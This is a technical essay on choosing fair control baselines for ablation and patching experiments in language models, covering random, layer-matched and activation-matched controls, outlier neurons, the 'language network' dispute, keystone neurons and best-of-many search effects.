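Removing the six attention layers gave a perplexity of 625, while four of the five random draws of six layers averaged 350. The fifth draw included the model's first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370, which raised the average over all five draws to 66 times the attention layers' figure. That single draw reversed the result, making the removal of the attention layers look far less damaging than the removal of random layers. Borobia and colleagues report this draw and advise caution.

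A random six of the 24 layers includes the first layer 25% of the time, so there was a 24% chance that none of the five draws would include it, in which case the paper could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. The factor of 66 also depends on averaging the perplexities. If we average the losses instead, it falls to about 2 at most.

For the 18 linear attention layers, the average perplexity for random neurons was 6.5 times as high as for the targeted ones. This comparison is hard to interpret because both versions of the model are ruined. A model that guessed uniformly would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, usually no more than a few hundred thousand tokens.

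### Matching neurons by layer

The first layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B uses linear attention, so a random set could include it but the attention set could not. The comparison therefore mixed layer type with layer position. Position can make a large difference. Each layer of Falcon-H1-0.5B, the other hybrid model, has an attention path and a second path that works more like a running memory. Removing the second path from the first third of the layers reduced MMLU accuracy from 56.8% to 25.5%, while removing it from the last third reduced accuracy only to 53.8%.

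Sets of neurons raise the same problem because they are rarely spread evenly over the layers. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler, 2025) used layer-matched random sets to test neurons that help Llama 3 8B predict nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

They started with partial sentences whose next word clearly had to belong to one of these classes. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the prediction by raising its activation in steps from zero to its actual value and adding up the effects. For each word class, they kept the 100 neurons in each layer that were most often in the top 5%, and some neurons were chosen for several classes. They then dropped neurons that appeared about as often for each class as the mix of sentences would predict. This left 5,228 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, or 1.1%.

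They disabled these neurons and gave the model 200 test sentences for each class. The table shows how often this changed the class of the predicted next word.

| Original word class | Chosen neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

The difference is large, and neither the number of neurons nor their layers can explain it. Saki Norouzi and colleagues don't report how many random sets they drew, but a random set would have to be very unusual to close a gap of this size.

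It is less clear that these are grammar neurons. The first steps of the search select neurons that contribute a lot to predicting the next word, which may matter for many kinds of prediction. Only the last step tests for a link with word class, and it removed 1,395 of the 6,623 remaining neurons, or about a fifth. These discarded neurons would have made a useful control. If disabling them changed the word class about as often as disabling 1,395 of the retained neurons, the effect of the retained neurons would come from their general importance.

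The outcome measure has a similar problem, since a model that produces nonsense will also change the word class often. The class changed least often when the original word was a noun, which would also happen if a damaged model tended to produce nouns.

### Patching in neurons from a safer model

Removal shows what a model loses without a set of neurons. Patching can test whether the set is enough to transfer an ability from one model to another. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models that had about 7 billion parameters each and are now several generations old. For each family, they fine-tuned the original model on conversations, then trained it further to avoid harmful answers.

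They ranked the MLP neurons by how much their activations differed between the conversational model and the safety-trained one. Then, before the conversational model wrote each token of an answer, they ran the safety-trained model on the same text and copied the activations of the 20,000 highest-ranked neurons into the conversational model. Another trained model scored the answers for harmfulness, with lower scores meaning safer answers.

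| | Conversational model | With 20,000 neurons patched | Safety-trained model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

These sets contain 5.7%, 4.4% and 2.9% of the three models' neurons. Patching 20,000 random neurons, the same number in each layer, had no effect. A t-test comparing the harmfulness scores gave p-values of about 0.000001 or less. But Chen and colleagues don't report how many random sets they drew. If they drew only a few, p-values this small can only reflect consistent differences between answers, and don't measure how much random sets differ from each other.

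The random baseline is close to zero partly because safety training changed most neurons very little. In Llama 2, only 876 of 341,248 neurons had a change score above 0.1. Patching a random neuron therefore usually replaces its activation with nearly the same value. The control rules out that patching any 20,000 neurons would have the same effect, but it mainly confirms that the new behaviour depends on the neurons whose activity changed most.

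Chen and colleagues also patched blocks of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking, and the effect faded quickly. These blocks are a better control than random neurons, because the neurons in the first blocks below the top had also changed more than most. But the top block contains the most changed neurons by definition, so no other block can match it in the amount of change.

The same sets had a much smaller advantage over random neurons in another test. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from neuron activity at the end of a prompt whether Llama 2's answer would be harmful. Its average accuracy over four test sets was 79.4% with 1,500 safety neurons and 78.8% with 1,500 layer-matched random neurons (averaged over five draws). The random neurons gave slightly better accuracy on three of the four test sets. With 150 neurons, accuracy was 77.8% for safety neurons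 and 75.0% for random ones. So information about whether an answer will be harmful is spread widely through the model, even though patching works only with particular neurons.

### 320 random sets for each Python construct

*Calibrated concept profiles* used the most random draws of the neuron studies, comparing each neuron set with 320 random sets. It studied how OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code, handles Python constructs such as loops. To find the neurons for a `for` loop, it compared activity at the word "for" when it starts a loop with activity at the same word in comments, strings and names. The set for each construct is the 5% of MLP neurons (7,373 of 147,456) with the largest difference relative to their normal variation.

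For the removal test, the study set these neurons to zero and measured the loss at places where the construct's grammar fixes the next token. It tested 16 constructs at three points in training. After 4.19 billion tokens, removing two of the 16 sets raised the loss more than removing any of the 320 random sets did. The number rose to eight after 83.9 billion tokens and was the same at the end of pretraining, after about 2 trillion. If the chosen sets were no different from random ones, the expected number at each point would be 0.05.

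The size of the effect varied a lot. In a separate run with 200 random sets, the loss rose more for the chosen sets than for the average random set, by a median of 0.06 early in training, 0.25 at the middle point and 0.40 at the end. A difference of 0.40 means the probability of the right token fell by a further factor of 1.5. For `try`, which begins a block of code that handles errors, the difference was 5.95, a further factor of about 380.

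At the end of training, 14 of the 16 sets did more damage than the average random set, but six of those 14 did less damage than at least one of the 320 random sets. This isn't strong evidence against those six, because a few of the random sets happened to include vital neurons. The other two sets did no more damage than the average random set, even though their neurons responded to the construct.

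The random sets matched the chosen ones in size but not by layer. The set for `for` loops includes neurons in every layer, and a large share of them also belong to the sets for many other constructs. Removing the set may therefore also damage the model's handling of those constructs, which a test only at `for`-loop positions can't detect.

### General and task-specific damage

Most of these studies leave the same question open, because they measure damage only on the task they used to choose the neurons.

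| Study | Parts removed or patched | Random draws | Matched by layer | Unrelated ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saki Norouzi and colleagues | 1.1% of neurons | Not reported | Yes | No |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | 1% of residual stream units | 4 | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 2.9% to 5.7% of neurons | Not reported for patching | Yes | Yes, predicting ordinary text |
| *Calibrated concept profiles* | 5% of neurons | 320 | No | No |
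| Borobia and colleagues | 6 or 18 of 24 layers | 3 for accuracy, 5 for perplexity | No | Five benchmarks, but no target task |

More random draws can't answer this question, because a search for grammar neurons may find neurons that every task depends on. To measure how much of the damage is specific, researchers also need to test the chosen and random sets on an unrelated task:

specific damage = (target drop, chosen − target drop, random) − (unrelated drop, chosen − unrelated drop, random)

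Suppose that removing a chosen set of neurons lowers accuracy by 30 points in grammar and 22 in arithmetic, while removing a random set lowers it by 5 and 4 points. The chosen set's excess damage is 25 points in grammar and 18 in arithmetic. The set does much more damage than random neurons, but only 7 points of that damage are specific to grammar.

The formula includes random removal on the unrelated task because some tasks are more fragile than others. When Borobia and colleagues removed the attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35% to 0%, while accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, only fell from 28.5% to 26.7%. Removing the linear attention layers instead also reduced GSM8K to 0%, and TruthfulQA only fell to 23.0%, so the first result is weak evidence that attention is specialised for mathematics. A mathematical problem needs several correct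 steps in a row, so almost any serious damage can ruin the answer. Even with the correction, the two tasks should be about equally hard for the intact model, because otherwise one may reach its floor first.

Chen and colleagues checked for general damage by measuring perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Patching the safety neurons raised it by at most 0.5, from 5.1 to 5.6 in the original Llama 2 model, so the patched models could still predict ordinary text. But the neurons were not specific to safety, which perplexity on general text would not have revealed. About 15,000 of them were also among the neurons that changed most during helpfulness training. Copying the activations of these shared neurons from a helpfulness-trained Llama 2 into the safety-trained one raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 and its harmfulness score by 9.7.

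Perplexity can improve even when a model loses the ability in question. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that respond to Hindi in its own script but not to Hindi in Latin letters. When they replaced these neurons' activity with averages from English text, perplexity fell to 0.31 times its original value, compared with 0.97 times when they used random neurons. It fell because the model had switched to fluent English.

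In another experiment, Verma and colleagues zeroed Hindi neurons that still responded to the language when its words were shuffled. Perplexity rose to 2.79 times its original value, compared with 1.06 times for random neurons. Zeroing neurons that responded only to the normal word order changed perplexity to 1.08 times its original value, compared with 0.95 times for random neurons. In that second comparison, removing the random neurons slightly improved the predictions, so random removal isn't always harmful when the sets are small.

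A study with many tasks can test for specificity without creating new ones. Kryvosheieva and colleagues had 67 unit sets and 67 matching grammar tests for each model. Removing each set in turn and running every test would show whether each set's removal does the most damage on its own test. Some sets would probably fail because they are nearly identical. The sets for two versions of agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "this book" and "these books", shared 86% of their units. For sets like these, it would be more useful to test whether removing them damages agreement in general more than other kinds of grammar.

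## Controls matched on weight size and activation size

Ablating a set of neurons can do more damage than ablating random sets just because the set contains outlier neurons, whose activations are far larger than those of other neurons. To rule out this explanation, researchers can compare the candidate set with the largest neurons in the model, or with other neurons of about the same size.

### Three rules for picking the largest components

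The simplest rule uses weight magnitude, as magnitude pruning does. A neuron has many weights, so the usual measure is their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

Activation magnitude is the average absolute value of a neuron's output over some text. The choice of text matters because a neuron may be much more active on code than on poetry.

The third rule multiplies the two measures. It comes from Wanda, a method for pruning language models without retraining. The score of the weight that connects input j to output i is

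score = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the norm of input j's values over a sample of text. A weight of 0.5 with an input of size 1 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.05 with an input of size 20 scores 1.0. Magnitude pruning would delete the weight of 0.05 first, although it contributes twice as much to the output. For a whole neuron, the equivalent score is its average activation times the norm of its outgoing weights, which is roughly the size of what it adds to the residual stream.

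Picking the units with the largest weights or activations requires no gradients and no search, so a more elaborate method should at least beat it. Beating random units is much easier. Suppose a layer's output has 4,096 units, and four of them are 20 times as large as the rest. A random 1% (41 units) includes any of the four only about 4% of the time. If the ordinary units have size 1, zeroing 41 of them moves the output a distance of √41, or about 6.4. Zeroing the four large units and 37 ordinary ones moves it √(4 × 400 + 37), or about 40.5. A search that found those four units would probably beat nearly every random set, but so would taking the 41 largest units.

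### The language network and the outlier objection

This problem is at the centre of a dispute about whether language models have a "language network", a group of units that specialise in language as certain regions of the human brain do. Neuroscientists find those regions with a localizer, a short experiment that compares brain activity in two conditions. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same method to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND", and recorded the units at the output of every layer. They then ranked the units by Welch's t-value:

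t = (average on sentences − average on non-words) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the unit's standard deviations in the two conditions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. The top 1% of units formed the language network, about 1,311 of 131,072 in Llama 3 8B.

Zeroing these units ruined the models' output. Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were zeroed. Zeroing even the top 0.125% reduced scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, averaged over ten models, compared with 0.1 for random units.

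Hanna and colleagues objected that the chosen units might be outliers, whose removal would break any ability. They point out that even storing the values of such neurons less precisely is disastrous for a model, and zeroing them is much more drastic. The random control can't rule this out, because AlKhamissi and colleagues drew the three random sets for each model from the units outside the chosen set. If the chosen set contained the outliers, none of the random sets could have included them.

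Hanna and colleagues also argue that methods based on activation differences tend to find outliers because outliers are large. This is not quite right for t-values. If all of a unit's activations were 20 times as large, the top and bottom of the formula would both grow by a factor of 20, and t would stay the same. But a large unit can still get a high t-value if it is very steady, as in this made-up example with 240 examples per condition:

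| Unit | Average on sentences | Average on non-words | Standard deviation | t | Amount removed by zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Large and steady | 20.2 | 20.0 | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.2 |

Both units' activations are 0.2 higher on sentences than on non-words. The large one ranks higher because it varies less, and zeroing it removes about 100 times the difference it was selected for. Replacing each unit's activation with its average on non-words would remove only that difference, so it would be a fairer test of whether the response to sentences matters.

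Hanna and colleagues based their objection on earlier research about outliers and did not check whether the language units were outliers. Some of the original findings don't depend on zeroing units, so damage from zeroing outliers can't explain them. The language units responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code, and small sets of them predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did. These findings show what the units respond to, but a model's performance may not depend on a unit just because it responds to language.

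### Controls made of the "least active" units

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that specialise in reasoning and in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Removing the chosen units did more harm than removing random ones in three of the ten models for reasoning and in four of the ten for theory of mind.

Two of the same researchers took part in a larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025). The team tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. The mathematics localizer compared 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones. The theory-of-mind localizer compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. The team zeroed the top 1% of units and compared the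 damage with that from 15 random sets and from the bottom 1%, which they describe as the least active units.

Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than the controls did on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, a set of 4,914 competition problems, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing either the top units or random ones. The top units weren't specific to their task either. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, accuracy fell further when Jamaa and colleagues removed the mathematics units than when they removed the theory-of-mind units.

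These results undermine the localizers for reasoning and theory of mind, but Jamaa and colleagues did not retest the language units. The theory-of-mind localizer was also weak. With only ten stories of each kind, about 1% of units would have a t-value above 2.55 by chance, even if no unit responded differently to the two kinds. A method that always takes the top 1% would select those units and report them as a network.

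Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used much more material, with 100 examples per condition and four kinds of scenario, including economic games and moral judgments. They kept only units with a statistically significant response, up to 1% of the model, and zeroed them in 20 language models. Their control was an equal number of "least active" units, but they defined these differently from Jamaa and colleagues. Three made-up units show the difference, assuming 100 examples per condition and a standard deviation of 1:

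| Average in target condition | Average in comparison condition | t | Role in Jamaa and colleagues | Role in Tsvilodub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | Candidate | Candidate |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | −3.5 | Control | Candidate |
| 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 | Neither | Control |

Jamaa and colleagues ranked units from the highest t-value to the lowest, so their bottom units are the ones that respond most strongly in the opposite direction. In the mathematics localizer, these units are reliably more active for easy sums than for hard ones. They may well carry information about arithmetic, which could explain why removing them does harm. The result on MATH is still evidence against the localizer, which was meant to pick out the units that matter most, but it doesn't show that inactive units matter more than active ones.

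Tsvilodub and colleagues instead ignored the sign and used the units with t-values closest to zero. These units don't respond to the contrast but can still be very active. For example, an outlier unit with the same large value in both conditions would qualify as a control, and removing it could do a lot of damage.

Removing their control units also lowered scores. On the log-odds scale of their regression, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25, only 0.06 more than removing the control units did. Removing the control units must therefore have lowered scores by about 0.19, or three-quarters as much. The corresponding figures for pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words, were 0.30 and 0.07. Both differences between candidate and control were small but credibly above zero, and they came mainly from three of the eight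 versions of the localizer.

The control is fair in that it matches the number of units and excludes those that respond to the contrast. But it doesn't match activation size or layer, and either could increase or reduce the difference in damage. Each localizer also provides only one least-active set per model, which doesn't show how much the damage varies between sets of nonresponsive units. Units that really are inactive would be a worse control, because zeroing an output that is already near zero changes almost nothing, so removing almost any candidate would do more damage. A better control would use many sets of nonresponsive units from the same layers, with activations as large as the candidate's.

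### Using another task's neurons as the control

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of the outlier problem by changing both the selection rule and the control. The study covered six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, it used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. It scored each MLP neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two problems by the gradient. The product estimates how much the answer would change in response.

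A large neuron with the same activation on both problems scores zero, so size alone isn't enough for a neuron to be selected. Han and colleagues also used resample ablation, which replaced an ablated neuron's activation with its activation on the other problem in the pair. This changes the activation only by the difference between the two problems, however large the neuron is.

They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, removed them and tested the model on each of the other tasks. Neurons that the same method selected for tasks in other domains served as controls of equal size.

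| Neurons removed | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Drop in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average drop was about ten times as large within a domain as across domains (25.9% against 2.5%). If the method had found outliers that every task needs, the two drops would be similar.

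The ablation method could explain part of this gap. A language neuron that has the same activation for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 stays unchanged during the arithmetic test, even if arithmetic depends on it. But Han and colleagues got similar results when they replaced activations with zeros or averages, which would have disrupted such a neuron.

This is good evidence that some neurons in large models are specific to language, and it makes the idea of a language network more plausible. It doesn't show that the units AlKhamissi and colleagues found are specific to language, because Han and colleagues used a different selection method and different models. Hanna and colleagues had found weaker evidence of specialisation in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their circuits for grammar and vocabulary tasks had a median overlap of 0.15 with one another, only slightly higher than their overlap of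 0.11 with circuits for reasoning and knowledge tasks. But the grammar and vocabulary circuits performed each other's tasks better than they performed the reasoning and knowledge tasks.

### Ninety neurons that every task needs

The outlier objection depends on a model having a few large neurons whose removal would break the model. Ji and colleagues searched for such neurons in May 2026 and called them keystone neurons. They count every row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in the attention heads, so Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.2 million neurons by this count.

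They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and a problem in Chinese. Within each type of weight matrix in each layer, they kept the neurons that were among the most active on all four prompts. They then ranked them by activation and removed larger and larger shares from the top of the list, checking the model's performance each time. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, removing 90 neurons was enough to reduce its scores on four benchmarks to zero. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B had 1,077 keystone neurons.

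Ji and colleagues ran several controls, the first of which used random neurons. The table gives accuracy on MMLU and on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The high-norm neurons are the ones with the largest weights. In the control for module type, all the random neurons came from one kind of weight matrix at a time, and the table gives the range over six kinds.

| Change to the model | Llama, MMLU | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, MATH500 |
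|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| Remove random neurons | 70.6% | 48.6% | 74.5% | 68.8% |
| Remove random neurons of one module type | 70.2–71.8% | 45.0–49.8% | 74.0–79.5% | 62.8–76.4% |
| Remove high-norm neurons | 67.6% | 29.5% | 45.2% | 10.8% |
| Remove keystone neurons | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replace keystone neurons with random neighbours | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

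Weight size explains far more of the damage than the number of neurons or the type of module. In Qwen, removing high-norm neurons caused 86% as much loss on MATH500 as removing keystone neurons, compared with 8% for random neurons. With only random sets as controls, almost the whole effect would have seemed unique to the keystone neurons. On MMLU, and in Llama, the percentage for high-norm neurons was much lower.

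Ji and colleagues also measured how many random neurons they had to remove from Llama to raise its perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, as much as removing the 90 keystone neurons did.

| Random neurons removed | MMLU | MATH500 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.3% | 49.6% | 11.8 |
| 4,288 | 69.8% | 40.4% | 12.3 |
| 8,576 | 57.9% | 22.0% | 14.9 |
| 14,272 | 49.7% | 13.0% | 19.0 |
| 43,136 | 21.4% | 0% | 142 |
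| 71,936 | 18.6% | 0% | 448 |
| 100,800 | 4.4% | 0% | 1,647 |
| 144,064 | 0% | 0% | 7,910 |

It took about 144,000 random neurons, 1,600 times as many, to bring all four benchmarks to zero. In the same table, removing 90 high-norm neurons did about as much damage on both MMLU and MATH500 as removing between 4,288 and 8,576 random ones, so each high-norm neuron was equivalent to roughly 50 to 100 random neurons.

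In the replacement test in the last row of the earlier table, Ji and colleagues replaced each keystone neuron with a random neuron from the same layer and the same type of module. The test shows that the zeros didn't cause the collapse, but it disrupts the same set of neurons, so it doesn't compare that set with another. In a similar test, fixing the neurons at their average activation also reduced every score to zero. Keystone neurons tend to vary little relative to their size, so this probably changed them much less than zeroing did. That suggests the model depends on their exact values from token to token.

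Ji and colleagues chose the neurons for their high activation, but the high-norm control matches them on weights. The most obvious missing control is to remove 90 other neurons with nearly the same activation, such as the next 90 in the ranking. Matching on the product of activation and weight size would be stricter still. Without one of these controls, the results don't support the paper's claim that keystone neurons are more than an arbitrary set of highly active ones. Ji and colleagues also chose the size of the set by checking when performance collapsed, which partly guaranteed that removing the set would cause a collapse.

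A score of zero may also exaggerate what the model has lost. Guessing on MMLU should score about 25%, so a model that scores zero has probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. Removing the keystone neurons from Qwen3 8B reduced all four benchmark scores to zero but raised perplexity on C4 only from 15.7 to 19.5, so the model could still predict ordinary text fairly well.

Even so, the study supports the main assumption behind the outlier objection. If a search for grammar neurons in Llama happened to select these 90, the chosen set would beat random sets of the same size on almost any test, whatever the other neurons in it did.

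### Moving other neurons just as far

Zeroing a neuron with an activation of 20 changes it much more than zeroing one with an activation of 0.1. A fair control might therefore match how much the ablation changes each neuron, as well as the number of neurons.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) reports such a control. The study looked for neurons specific to one of seven languages. For each neuron, it recorded the distribution of activations in every language and measured how much each pair of distributions overlapped, from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical). It selected the 2,972 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for which one language's distribution was clearly separate from those of the other six.

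To test the French neurons, the study gave the model French text and replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other six languages. But the selection method tends to pick neurons whose activations in French differ greatly from those in other languages, so the replacement changes their activations a lot. Changing any neurons' activations that much might do the same damage.

The control used random neurons from outside the selected sets, with the same number in each layer. The study measured how many standard deviations the replacement moved each set of language neurons. It then moved the random neurons the same number of their own standard deviations from their normal average. The last two columns show how much the loss rose on text in the target language.

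| Language | Neurons | Distance moved (standard deviations) | Rise in loss, language neurons | Rise in loss, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 188 | 1.61 | 1.466 | 0.010 |
| Chinese | 27 | 1.85 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| French | 780 | 2.12 | 1.208 | 0.021 |
| Spanish | 616 | 2.05 | 1.843 | 0.014 |
| Vietnamese | 199 | 1.91 | 1.662 | 0.007 |
| Indonesian | 915 | 2.04 | 0.605 | 0.028 |
| Japanese | 247 | 2.17 | 1.596 | 0.010 |
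| Average | | | 1.198 | 0.013 |

Moving random neurons just as far raised the loss in the target language by 0.013, about 1% of the effect of moving the language neurons. It raised the loss in the other languages by the same amount, whereas moving the language neurons raised it by only 0.006 there. The damage from moving the language neurons was therefore specific to the target language. The ratio alone can mislead, however. Moving the Chinese neurons did 15 times as much damage as moving random ones, by the paper's unrounded figures, but both effects were too small to matter. Most of the Chinese neurons also responded to Japanese, so the study put them in a separate group.

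A control that matches only the number of neurons can't rule out that any neurons would do this much harm if an ablation pushed them equally far from their normal range. This experiment rules that out for distances measured in standard deviations, but it doesn't rule out an effect of absolute size. Moving a neuron by two standard deviations changes its activation by 1.0 if its standard deviation is 0.5, but by only 0.1 if its standard deviation is 0.05. The random neurons may vary less or have smaller outgoing weights, and either would make ablating them change the residual stream less than ablating the language neurons does.

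Another experiment in the paper gives some idea of how much absolute size matters. It ranked neurons by the absolute distance between their activations in different languages instead of by overlap, which puts the most variable neurons first. The top 2,972 neurons in this ranking raised the loss by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.20 for the original selection. The overlap method did 92 times as much damage as random neurons but only about twice as much as ranking by absolute distance. The factor of two is the better measure of what the overlap method gained by ignoring scale.

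Distance also explains why some important neurons look unimportant in other tests. Zeroing the 188 English neurons raised the loss by only 0.011, whereas setting them to their average activation on other languages raised it by 1.466. On English text, most of these neurons have activations just below zero, so zeroing barely changes them. A rule based on activation size would tend to miss them for the same reason.

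### Matching too much

Matching on size can also hide a real effect. Epidemiologists call a version of this problem overmatching. A study of whether smoking causes lung cancer would go wrong if it compared smokers only with non-smokers who had equally damaged lungs, because lung damage is part of how smoking causes cancer. If a mechanism works through large activations, comparing it with a control that has equally large activations removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

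Suppose removing a candidate set of neurons lowers accuracy by 30 points, removing random neurons lowers it by 2, and removing other neurons with equally large activations lowers it by 24. The candidate set's effect is 28 points larger than that of the random neurons but only 6 points larger than that of the matched ones. If removing large neurons does damage mainly because zeroing them disrupts the rest of the model, the 6 points are a better estimate of the candidate set's role in the task. If the model uses large activations to carry out the task, some of the other 22 points also reflect that role, and matching wrongly removes them. The three scores are consistent with both explanations, so we can't use them to determine which is true.

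Keystone neurons may be an example of overmatching. Ji and colleagues multiplied these neurons' outputs by various factors in two Qwen models, and performance fell steeply when the factor was well above or well below 1. When they scaled random neurons instead, performance held up over a much wider range of factors. The size of the keystone neurons' outputs therefore seems to be part of how they work. A control matched exactly on activation would have to come from the few other neurons that are just as active, and many of those may belong to the same mechanism. Removing the control neurons might then do equal damage, which would make the keystone neurons look ordinary even though the model can't work without them.

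Researchers can reduce this risk by reporting the random and matched controls side by side, and by changing the neurons less drastically. Resample ablation, for example, leaves most of a large neuron's activation intact, so any damage is more likely to come from the information it carries. Testing the candidate on other tasks also helps, because the comparison then uses the same neurons and no matching is necessary.

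## Running the same search where there is nothing to find

A comparison set can match the candidate in size, layer and activation and still be an unfair baseline, because the candidate is usually the best set found by a search, while the comparison set is a single random draw.

### The best of many random sets

Suppose random sets of heads have a mean score of 0.20 on some task, and the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. A researcher who draws 10,000 sets and keeps the best one will get a score of about 0.39, because the highest of 10,000 normal draws is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean.

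| Sets tried | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.44 |

Suppose a researcher scores 10,000 random sets and keeps the best one. If the researcher then compares it with 100 new random sets, it will outscore all of them 99% of the time, because the best of all 10,100 sets is nearly always among the first 10,000. Whenever it does, it gets the lowest rank p-value that 100 draws allow. A fairer comparison is with the best of another 10,000 random sets, which it would outscore only half the time.

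Part of the winner's lead may be luck with the test prompts. A set's score is its real performance plus noise that depends on which prompts the researcher used. Suppose the real differences between sets have a standard deviation of 0.03 and the noise has one of 0.04. Variances add (0.0009 + 0.0016 = 0.0025), so the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. Real differences make up 36% of the variance, so on average 36% of the winner's lead of 0.19 will remain on new prompts, and its score will fall from 0.39 to about 0.27.

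Testing on held-out data therefore removes 0.12 of the lead. The other 0.07 remains because this set does the task better than a typical one. But a search through 10,000 sets will find a set like this whenever sets differ at all, so the 0.07 isn't evidence of a dedicated mechanism. If there were enough prompts to remove all the noise, and the sets' scores still had a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner would score the same 0.39 on held-out data.

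Most searches use gradients to move towards better sets rather than drawing sets at random, so we can't count how many sets they have tried, and they can reach scores that random draws would practically never produce. The scores they reach depend partly on how many choices they can make. Choosing five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is equivalent to making about 29 yes-or-no decisions, while choosing a mask over 266,000 weights takes 266,000. The simplest way to measure what a search can achieve without a real mechanism is to run it where there isn't one, as Su and colleagues did when they chose tickets using scrambled images.

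### Masks that make untrained networks work

An untrained network is a good place to try this search because it can't yet do anything. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) applied masks to networks with random weights, changing only which weights they kept. With no mask or a random one, an untrained network classified handwritten digits at the chance level of 10%.

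The first masks came from a trained copy of the same network. Keeping only the weights that were largest after training, but at their untrained values, gave nearly 40% accuracy. Keeping only those that also had the same sign before and after training gave about 80%. Training could affect the masked network only through the choice of which weights to keep.

They then searched for masks directly. Each weight got a probability of being kept, and gradient descent adjusted the probabilities to reduce classification errors while the weights stayed fixed. In one version, they also scaled up the remaining weights to make up for the removed ones. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

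| Network | Same-sign mask | Learned mask | Learned mask, rescaled | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 23.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, six convolutional layers | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

(Each masked figure is the best over several pruning levels, which is a small case of the best-of-many problem.)

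Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, got similar results on ImageNet. Their method scores each weight and uses only the top-scoring share in each layer. It also keeps updating the scores of unused weights, so a weight can return if it would help. With 30% of its weights kept, an untrained Wide ResNet-50 reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34, which has slightly more weights than this subnetwork. The full Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1% after training.

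That result used random weights that had the same size within each layer and differed only in sign. With normally distributed weights, the subnetwork reached 67.95%.

Ramanujan and colleagues explain why good subnetworks should exist. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of working well, and there are S of them, the probability that none works is roughly

P(none works) = (1 − q)^S

A network with 1,000 weights has about 10^299 subnetworks that keep exactly half of them. Even if q, the chance that a random subnetwork works, were 10^−100, we would expect about 10^199 to work. The formula treats subnetworks as independent, which is wrong because they share weights, but the expected number is S × q either way.

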